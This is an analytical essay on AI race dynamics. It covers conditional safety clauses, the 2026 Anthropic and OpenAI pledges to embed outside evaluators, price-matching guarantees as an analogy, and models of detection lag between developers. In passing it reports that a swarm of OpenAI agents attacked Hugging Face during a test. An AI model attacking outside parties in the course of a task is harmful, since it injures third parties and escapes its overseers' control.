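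A high enough risk can also make restraint stable without any clause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the threshold, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, both racing and holding back are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. If the danger is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not.

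They also show, under more general assumptions, that the threat that both firms will race later can give them a reason to hold back now. That supports the mutual assurance hypothesis, but the threat in their model is less dangerous to carry out than a threat to lower safeguards. In the model, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the other can race to catch up without adding danger, and it does so in their restrained equilibrium. A developer that removes its filters because a rival has none does add danger, unless the same people would have misused the rival's model anyway. The result lends more support to clauses about the pace of development, such as Anthropic's promises to delay, than to clauses about relaxing safeguards.

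### Promises that wait for each other

Carrying out an upward clause makes the world safer, so these clauses avoid the problem of threatening a catastrophe. But somebody has to go first. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. If one pays first, the other may be tempted to cheat, and if they expect cheating, they may never agree. He suggested dividing the gift into small instalments, so that each could test the other's good faith at little cost.

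Even if two developers are honest, they may not adopt a safeguard. Suppose they publish the same upward clause, in which each promises to adopt a costly safeguard if the other does. They keep their promises if both adopt it, but also if neither does, because neither has promised to go first.

A downward clause has the same logical form as an upward one, because a developer that keeps its safeguards unless its rival drops them has promised to keep them if its rival does. But two developers with downward clauses start with strong safeguards and keep them until one drops them, while two with upward clauses start without the additional safeguard and remain without it until one adopts it.

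Theorists have found ways to write mutual promises that do not stall. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that chooses restraint if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both submit it, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else meets with defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. A defector gets no head start because the other program's response is fixed before either acts. Tennenholtz showed that players can reach any feasible outcome this way if it gives each at least what they could secure alone.

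Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result for two players in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, which determines that player's action based on the device the other player has chosen. This avoids the circle because each device responds to the other player's commitment rather than their action. Players may also choose not to commit to anything.

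AI developers could use the same idea by tying a promise to the text of a rival's policy. Each would promise to adopt a certain safeguard from the day a rival publishes the same promise. Once two developers had published it, both would have to adopt the safeguard, even if neither had done so yet. Anthropic's scenarios instead depend on competitors' conduct, which Anthropic has to find out and judge.

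However, the theorems cover programs and commitment devices, which execute automatically, whereas a company interprets its own policy and can amend it. The theorems also show only that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, and two programs that always defect are in equilibrium as well.

A simpler way out is for A to adopt the safeguard regardless of what B does. B can then keep its own promise only by adopting it too. This works less well with three or more developers if each waits for all the others, as Anthropic does in its scenario for careful competitors. One developer going first then does not oblige any of the others to follow, because each is bound only once all the others have acted.

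### The matched pledges of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods. Anthropic moved first, committing to this unconditionally in September 2026. Amodei's two other steps, common standards among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments, would need other parties. He regarded the evaluators as the key to verifying promises to slow down, so Anthropic's step would also make the conditional ones easier to trust.

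OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea on X and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. No clause obliged him to, since the only clause in OpenAI's framework that depends on competitors allows it to lower its standards.

The exchange looks like upward reciprocity, but Altman had other reasons to agree. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said the need to slow down had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. OpenAI was also under pressure to accept outside scrutiny after a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to use independent auditors or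 evaluators. OpenAI might well have invited some evaluators in without Amodei's example, though perhaps without promising them employee-like access.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge about a month later. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The clearest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Apollo set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts on X.

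| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
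| Conversations with staff | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo may publish what it learns only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine is citing OpenAI's own footnote here.

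Several critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher recently fired by OpenAI, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the arrangements fall short, and noted that OpenAI had cited the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

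Anthropic's outside reviewers have different degrees of editorial control. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking companies to leave evaluators full editorial control. SecureBio does not have that control, and even METR must accept some redactions. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

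OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of employee-like access but only partly matched the access Anthropic gave. That was still more than OpenAI had offered before, and because both companies had made the same promise, outsiders could compare what each delivered and easily see the shortfall. But Anthropic had attached no condition to its promise, so it would not respond if OpenAI did less. OpenAI risked criticism and perhaps the loss of some recruits.

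At the end of November Amodei took another step alone. Besides delaying the training of Anthropic's next model, he announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the wait absurdly short for the danger involved. It probably is too short as protection, but a short wait has an advantage as one of Schelling's instalments because a rival could easily match it. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a delay, because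 it concerns future systems and requires little of OpenAI now.

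## What price-matching guarantees show about matching promises

The pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged in 2026 are too recent to show how matching promises work over time, but price-matching guarantees in shops have a longer record. Many shops promise that a customer who finds the same product cheaper elsewhere can have it at the lower price. Such a guarantee can keep prices high, even though it looks like a sign of fierce competition, because a rival gains little from cutting its price if the shop will match the cut and keep its customers. Salop (1982), in *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, worked out how this happens, and Edlin (1997), in *Do Guaranteed-Low-Price Policies Guarantee High Prices*, argued that it can happen even without any agreement between sellers.

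For AI developers, the high price stands for strong safeguards and the undercut for a careless release.

### Two shops

Salop's example has two firms, each of which can charge a high or a low price. The table shows their profits, with A's first.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
| **A charges the low price** | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

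The numbers are illustrative. If only one firm undercuts, it takes most of the other's customers and earns 140, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, as the two developers do.

Suppose both firms are shops that promise to match each other's prices. If B cuts its price, A's customers ask A for the same price and stay. Both shops then sell at the low price and each earn 70, so B has reduced its own profit from 100 to 70. Since neither shop can undercut the other, neither wants to leave the high price.

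Matching also makes it safe to raise the price first. If both shops charge the low price and A raises its posted price, A still has to match B's price for anyone who asks, so it still earns 70. B gains nothing by waiting, and once it raises its price too, both earn 100. A developer that returned to restraint alone lost out during its rival's head start, but the shop avoids that loss because it matches at the moment of each sale. The guarantee also follows B's price up as well as down, so A's customers pay more when B raises its price. OpenAI's downward clause lacks this return rule.

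If only A promises to match, the promise restrains B but not A. B would earn 70 by undercutting A, while A could still undercut B and earn 140 until B responded. OpenAI's downward clause has been similarly one-sided since Anthropic dropped its own.

Salop also describes a way to deter price cuts without matching them. Each firm signs a contract with an outsider that requires it to pay a penalty of 50 whenever it undercuts its rival and the rival does not follow. Undercutting then earns 90 instead of 140, less than the 100 from keeping the price high.

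### Matching clauses in supply contracts

Manufacturers make similar promises to business customers. Under a meeting-competition clause, a seller matches a competitor's lower offer or, in a common version, may release the customer from the contract instead. Salop quotes one from the market for lead additives, which refiners mixed into petrol to stop engines from knocking. The buyer had to give satisfactory evidence that a responsible manufacturer had offered a product of equal quality at a lower delivered cost. The buyer could not take a better offer without telling its supplier, so the clause exposed discounts that a competitor would have preferred to keep secret.

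The option to release the customer weakens the clause as a deterrent, because a competitor can expect the seller to let a customer go when matching would mean selling at a loss. Salop notes that a seller who cares most about deterring discounts may leave the option out and accept such losses. OpenAI has a similar option, since its clause permits it to relax its safety standard but does not require it to.

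In a most-favoured-customer (or most-favoured-nation) clause, a seller promises a customer the lowest price it gives to anyone else, so a discount for one customer becomes a discount for all who have the clause. This works like a penalty for cutting prices. The US Justice Department alleged that General Electric and Westinghouse had used such clauses to coordinate the prices of large turbine generators.

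But a seller that makes its own discounts expensive also makes it expensive to retaliate. In another of Salop's examples, a competitor offers discounts to a few of the seller's customers. The seller earns 80 if it ignores this and 60 if it cuts its price for everybody, the only kind of cut its clause allows. The competitor can therefore predict that the seller will do nothing. The conditions in OpenAI's downward clause have a similar effect, because they make it harder for the company to relax its standards and so weaken any threat to do so in response to a careless rival.

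A seller can make up for this weakness by also promising to match competitors, because it then has to respond to their price cuts. Hviid and Shaffer (2008) found in *Matching Own Prices, Rivals' Prices, or Both* that the two promises reinforce each other.

### The Ethyl case

In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, brought a case against the makers of lead additives. Du Pont and Ethyl had about 72 percent of the market in 1974, and PPG and Nalco had the rest. The FTC's *Initial Decision* (1981) sets out the charge that Ethyl and Du Pont had promised each buyer the lowest price they gave any other customer. FTC (1983) found that these clauses, together with giving notice of price increases earlier than the contracts required, were unfair methods of competition. According to Salop, all four companies also offered meet-or-release clauses, but the complaint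 did not include them.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984). Ethyl had introduced its clause decades earlier, when it had no competitors, to assure small refiners that they would not pay more than large ones. Competition also continued despite the clauses. Nalco sold more than 80 percent of its additives at a discount, and by 1979 PPG was discounting 58 percent of its sales. Other possible causes of the high prices included the small number of sellers, shrinking demand, and refiners who did not much mind what the additives cost.

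The case is therefore poor evidence that the clauses kept prices up, but it does show that companies can compete in other ways when prices stay the same. Ethyl and Du Pont responded to the discounts by offering free equipment, training and late billing, which were much harder for competitors to detect and value than price cuts. AI developers that matched one another's visible safeguards could likewise cut back on less visible ones, such as monitoring how their own staff use a model.

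### Replies to the theory

*Hassle costs* (Hviid and Shaffer, 1999) showed that the effort of claiming a match can stop price-matching guarantees from keeping prices high. Suppose shops A and B both charge $100 and guarantee to match each other's prices, but claiming a refund takes $1 worth of a customer's time. If B cuts its price to $99.50, A's customers do better to buy from B than to claim 50 cents from A. A can then undercut B in the same way, and so on until competition has driven the price down. If the shops are alike, guarantees cannot raise prices at all, however small the hassle. If they differ, guarantees can raise prices, but not to the level that would maximise the shops' joint profit.

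That result assumes that the shops set their prices at the same time. Trost (2016), in *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders*, found that when one shop sets its price first, guarantees can raise prices as long as the hassle is below a certain threshold. AI developers release models one after another, so the timing in Trost's model may fit them better.

Under a downward clause, the developer bears the hassle of carrying out an investigation and justifying its response. A rival could weaken its safeguards by too little to make that worthwhile, then do it again. A strict standard of proof makes this easier.

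Some shops promise to beat a competitor's price instead of matching it. In Edlin's example, a shop posts a price of $250 and promises to beat any lower price by 10 percent of the difference. If a competitor posts $200, customers who know about the offer pay $195. The shop has undercut its competitor without changing its posted price, so a competitor that matches only posted prices would not respond. The economist Kenneth Corts argued that such offers restore competition. Edlin replied that they do not if shops also match the final price. Some buyers told him that shops do this, although the advertisements often say otherwise, but that evidence was anecdotal.

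No developer has made the equivalent of a price-beating guarantee, which would be a promise to be less careful than its least careful rival. OpenAI promises to stay stricter than such a rival.

Guarantees may also serve purposes unrelated to deterring competitors. *Price-Matching Guarantees* (Moorthy and Winter, 2006) treats them as a signal of low prices. A cheap shop can offer a guarantee at little expense because its customers will rarely find a better price, whereas an expensive shop would have to pay out often. Customers who do not know the prices can therefore take the guarantee as a sign that the shop is cheap. Edlin describes another use, which is to charge the lower price to customers who compare prices and the posted price to everyone else.

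A downward clause is a poor signal of care because a careless developer could publish the same clause without giving anything up. An upward clause is a better signal because it could oblige a careless developer to do expensive safety work. A developer could also sort its customers, applying strict filters to most and loosening them for a large one that threatened to leave, and its published policy would look the same.

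### What happened to prices

*Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed field study. On 27 May 2015, Shell's petrol stations in Germany began automatically giving loyalty club members a price at most 2 cents a litre above the cheapest nearby competitor's. Until then, stations had lowered their prices during the day and raised them in the evening. On 24 June, Aral, the other leading chain, raised prices by 3 cents at 12:01 at 150 of its 254 stations in the study region. Within three hours, 168 of Shell's 189 stations had followed. Over the next weeks, most other stations adopted the midday increase as well.

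Cabral and colleagues explain this with a model in which only some customers can use the guarantee. In their example, the high price is 5, the low price is 4, half the customers always buy from the same seller, and half are entitled to a match. Their formulas give these profits for each sales period.

| | No guarantee | One seller offers a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the low price | 4 each | 4 each |
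| Both charge the high price | 5 each | 5 each |
| The seller with the guarantee raises its price alone | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| The other seller keeps its price low | 6 | 5 |

With a price-matching guarantee, a firm loses less by raising its price first, and its rival gains nothing immediately by refusing to follow. Even incomplete matching can therefore help cooperation start and last. This suggests that a careful AI developer would lose less by going first if it could respond at least partly to a rival that did not follow.

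To test the explanation, Cabral and colleagues compared stations that Shell's guarantee covered with stations it did not cover. Covered stations were more likely to copy the midday increase, and the difference was larger near a Shell station, where they assumed more drivers would be club members. Distance from an Aral station, which had no guarantee, did not have the same effect. No midday increases occurred in the same period of 2014. The average station's price at 1:30 pm rose by about 2 cents a litre. That is a little over 1 percent of the pump price, but a lot for a business with low profit margins.

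Two details fit the explanation less well. In the model, the guarantee encourages the seller that offers it to raise its price first, but on 24 June Aral moved first. The study's coefficients also imply that covered stations nearer to a Shell station were about as likely to raise their prices as those farther away. The gap between covered and uncovered stations widened near a Shell because uncovered stations there were less likely to raise their prices, which the model does not explain. The guarantee probably helped the two largest chains raise prices, but they might have done so without it.

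Cabral and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. Hess and Gerstner (1991) found that grocery prices were higher for products covered by a matching guarantee. Zhuo (2017) found that prices rose 6 percent after two American retailers introduced guarantees. By contrast, Máñez (2006) followed three supermarkets in Coventry, England, and found lower prices after one of them promised to beat prices in the mid-1990s. Shops choose when to offer a guarantee and on which products, so some of these differences may have other causes.

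Laboratory markets avoid that problem because the experimenter controls costs and demand. In experiments by Fatás and Máñez and by Dugar, both published in 2007, matching guarantees pushed prices up towards the level sellers would choose together. Overall, the evidence supports the theory best where matching is automatic and exact, or nearly so, and the gains outside the laboratory look modest.

### How far the analogy goes

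The parts of a guarantee correspond to those of a downward clause as follows.

| Price-matching guarantee | Downward clause |
|---|---|
| High price | Strong safeguards |
| A competitor's lower price | A rival's careless release |
| Promise to match the lower price | Permission to relax safeguards |
| Shell's markup of 2 cents | Margin by which the developer stays stricter |
| Customer who shows proof of the lower price | Nobody with a similar role |
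| Court that can enforce the promise | Nobody; the developer interprets its own policy |
| Price returns when the competitor's does | Return rule, if there is one |

Price-matching guarantees have no counterpart to upward clauses. A shop would have to promise its customers to raise prices whenever its competitors did, and no customer would want that.

Customers enforce price-matching guarantees because they want the money. A customer who finds a lower price can bring in a receipt or an advertisement, and can complain or sue if the shop refuses to match it. Salop regards this as a main advantage of putting the promise in a sales contract, since buyers may spot discounts more easily than competitors do and have a reason to enforce the promise. By contrast, users who notice that an AI model has weak filters may want them weak, so they have little reason to report it. No one outside the developer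 has a contract that entitles them to a response, either.

A price is also a single number, whereas safeguards include many measures, some of which developers have good reason to keep secret. Even for prices, matching on Shell's scale relied on unusually good information. Since 2013, German law has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time. AI developers publish much less about their safeguards, and what they publish is harder to compare.

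Mistakes also do more harm in AI than in retail. A shop that matches a price by mistake loses a little money on a few sales and can stop the next day. A developer that relaxes its filters by mistake can restore them on a model it runs itself, but it cannot take back instructions that users have already obtained. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot restore the filters either.

Price-matching guarantees and downward safety clauses differ most in how they affect people outside the contest. Economists worry that guarantees deter price cuts, because high prices hurt buyers. If a guarantee fails to deter a price cut, buyers pay less. A downward clause that deters carelessness protects the public, but one that fails exposes the public to two careless developers instead of one.

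Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of being careless if a developer promises to keep its safeguards regardless, and a 20 percent chance if the promise has a downward clause. Suppose also that the developer would keep the unconditional promise but would use the clause to relax if the rival was careless, and that each poorly protected system adds the same risk, *r*. The expected risk is 0.3*r* without the clause and 0.2 × 2*r*, or 0.4*r*, with it. Under these assumptions, the clause must more than halve the chance of carelessness to make the public safer. A smaller reduction would be enough if the same people would have misused either system, or if the developer would have relaxed anyway. The price studies provide little evidence on whether a clause could deter carelessness that well, because a guarantee can be profitable for a shop even if it deters only some undercutting.

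## Racing or holding back when rivals see each other late

German petrol stations can see one another's prices in real time, but an AI developer can use a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. The detection lag is the time between a developer abandoning restraint and its rivals finding out. If the lag is too long, the prospect of rivals responding no longer deters a developer from defecting.

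Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. They choose only once, so no developer can watch a rival and react. *Who's Driving?* (2025), a paper on cooperation between AI developers, criticises the 2016 paper for proposing no concrete mechanism to keep cooperation stable. Newer models let the race unfold over time. The most useful for this section is *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because Fudenberg and Koh also work out what happens when each firm sees the other's progress late.

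### A race against a moving safety threshold

In that model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so racing for two time units adds two units of capability.

Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The disaster arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further ahead of safety, but the arithmetic is simplest when it is constant. At a constant hazard of 0.75, the disaster takes an average of 1.33 time units to arrive.

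A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). The number α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Take α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and suppose that both firms start exactly at the safety threshold. They can stay on it by both developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(α − β), and for each unit of current profit the future is worth

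1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.4.

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as extra discounting. With a hazard of 0.75, racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 0.364.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Below that cutoff, a firm can guarantee itself more by racing than joint pacing would give it, so joint pacing cannot last.

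However, a hazard above 0.5 does not rule out racing. Suppose a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed *g* for a moment, it avoids the hazard for that moment but gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth in its profits, while its rival gives up nothing. Slowing is worthwhile for the leader only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here.

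| Hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium; permanent joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing is not |

The table describes firms that respond only to the current state of the race. If the hazard grows with the leader's distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace the varying hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

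Both cutoffs fall as safety research speeds up. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.75 would rule out the racing equilibrium. A more dangerous technology also favours restraint if the firms recognise the danger. These firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

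Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Firms already past the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, forgoing growth while the hazard continues. In the example, two equally advanced firms prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 0.085 time units. If it is longer, they race for good, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. The limit is so short partly because the example's hazard does not rise as the firms move further from safety. Even so, developers who believe that safety research is far behind may conclude that it is too late to wait.

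### The threat to race forever

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. One way to support pacing is a grim trigger strategy, in which each firm paces until either one races, after which both race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent joint pacing can be an equilibrium if and only if each firm prefers it to permanent joint racing at every capability level along the way. The result holds for many kinds of profit function, but it requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − *g*)α. Under that condition, racing is a firm's best response to a racing rival, so the threat to race is believable even though carrying it out leaves both firms worse off. In the example, racing reduces the value of each firm's future from 0.4 to 0.364.

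No developer has promised anything as harsh as a grim trigger. OpenAI's downward clause is a weaker deterrent but does less damage if OpenAI has misjudged the rival.

Pacing is also possible without a grim trigger. In the equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state, a leader on the threshold may slow to speed *g* until its rival catches up, and then both pace. Whether slowing is worthwhile depends on what the rival will do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead and its rival will always race. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows until the rival draws level and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

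Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead lapses at about the point where joint pacing would begin in the model. After that, Anthropic could be obliged to delay only under its scenario for careful competitors, so a rival that is catching up has little assurance that Anthropic would keep holding back.

### How late is too late

To study late detection, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm deploys its models a fixed time *L* after developing them. Until then, a model earns nothing, adds no risk and stays hidden from the other firm. Both firms start by pacing on the safety threshold.

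A firm that starts racing has *L* time units before its rival sees anything unusual. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* units of capability, which it keeps even if the rival races from that moment on. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.75, their formula for the value of secret racing reduces to

*B*(*L*) = 0.444 − 0.081 exp(−2.25*L*).

With no lag, *B*(*L*) is 0.364, the same as if both firms had raced from the beginning. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.444, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing is worth 0.4, which *B*(*L*) reaches at a lag of about 0.27 time units. At longer lags, each firm does better by racing in secret, even though it knows that its rival will eventually find out and race too.

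The calculation has the same form as the one for matching in the prisoner's dilemma. *B*(*L*) is a weighted average of 0.444 and 0.364, and the weight on 0.444 corresponds to the head start. Restraint holds in this example if that weight is at most 45 percent, compared with 50 percent under the earlier illustrative payoffs.

The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
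|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A secret racer runs the same risk of disaster as everyone else, so greater danger makes cheating less attractive and late detection less harmful. Faster safety research has a similar effect. With a hazard of 0.75, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.27 to 0.83. Patience also helps, and halving the discount rate to 1.5 lengthens the tolerable lag to 0.63.

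The lag of 0.27 time units does not translate into weeks, because the numbers do not come from data about AI companies, but it can be interpreted through profits. At that lag, just before the rival's faster development reaches the market, the racer earns about 30 percent more than it would have by pacing. If the rival could respond before the advantage grew that large, secret racing would not pay.

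A short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, even when the hazard is high.

For a downward clause, the relevant delay includes the time the developer takes to act on what it sees. OpenAI's strict standard of proof guards against mistakes, but a defector would keep its advantage while OpenAI investigated. The delay also depends on the trigger. If only a release counts, the developer can't respond until the rival has finished all its internal work. OpenAI's wider trigger, which includes unreleased systems, could shorten the delay if OpenAI can find out about them.

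The model fixes the lag in advance, but a real developer chooses when to deploy. A developer that wanted to race unseen could delay deployment for longer, though it would lose the income from deploying earlier.

### What embedded evaluators change

Companies are usually reluctant to reveal unfinished work, but Fudenberg and Koh conclude that they can benefit from committing to reveal it. When describing the gap between internal and public capabilities, they cite a May 2026 METR report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. They also name METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, an outside team inside a company, that could shorten or remove the detection lag. In the worked example, neither firm could sustain pacing with a lag of 0.5 time units, but pacing would be an equilibrium if the lag were cut to 0.1.

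A firm is more tempted to race in secret the longer its rival would take to notice. An evaluator at Anthropic therefore reassures OpenAI but gives Anthropic no information about OpenAI. Both companies need an evaluator, as does any other developer close enough to the frontier to profit from racing. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made by late November 2026 covered only part of the industry, and unevenly.

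Evaluator access is not enough either, because rivals also have to learn what the evaluator found. Both companies kept some say over redactions, and a company would want to redact the abilities of an unreleased model. If the evaluator reports only every few months, rivals can also learn of an advance months late, however much the evaluator sees in the meantime. A brief public notice that a company's internal models had advanced faster than it had promised might be enough for deterrence. The notice could omit technical details, although competitors would still learn something about how far ahead the company was.

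Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators' main task is to check whether a company follows its safety practices. They would also need to be asked to track the speed of development, because reviewing weapons filters might never reveal that a company had begun to race.

Evaluators could matter more in practice than in the model, which treats AI systems as harmless until deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. If internal systems can cause disasters, late detection also leaves the people at risk unaware of the danger. The model further assumes that development has the same top speed however capable a firm's systems become. If a hidden system helped its developer build the next one faster, the secret lead would grow more quickly and the tolerable lag would probably shrink. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research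 limits this advantage a little, but rivals have not made the same promise.

### When a rival cannot see that you have stopped

A lag can also hide a rival's restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from that exchange. In its model, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the risk disappears once both have stopped.

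If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither advances past the point at which it would stop even if it believed its rival would make no further progress. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If they see each other's decisions late, the firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival notices.

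The example uses a discount rate of 0.1, a constant hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. For each unit of current profit, the future is worth 10 if both firms stop at once and only 1.18 if they race forever. Stopping first beats endless racing if the average lag is below 15 time units. That threshold is surprisingly long, since racing brings disaster after one time unit on average, but the gain from a safe future is so large that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time justifies stopping. Above 15 units, endless racing is an equilibrium.

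The tolerable lags of 0.27 and 15 units come from different problems. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the lag protects a firm that secretly speeds up, while in *Racing to Ruin* it exposes a firm that stops. The discount rates also differ by a factor of 30. Neither paper gives a general figure for how quickly AI developers would need to detect each other's conduct.

Quick detection also tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, which carries the technology further into danger. If detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection lag.

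Waiting becomes a bigger problem when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that otherwise the other is a type that never stops. With the same payoffs, faster detection has the following effect.

| Average lag, in time units | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
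| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race forever |

In the middle range, news about a rival arrives quickly enough that a firm would rather wait for proof than stop on trust, but too slowly for anyone to risk stopping first. Improving monitoring to this level therefore removes the only equilibrium in which rational firms stop. When news arrives faster still, two rational firms are less likely to race forever the more they trust each other.

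Anthropic's scenario for careful competitors amounts to waiting for confirmation. If every developer adopted a similarly cautious upward clause, accurate and frequent reports from embedded evaluators could encourage each to wait for the others. An unconditional first step, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, would give the evaluators something to confirm.

### More competitors, and a strategy that copies

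Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies the number of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

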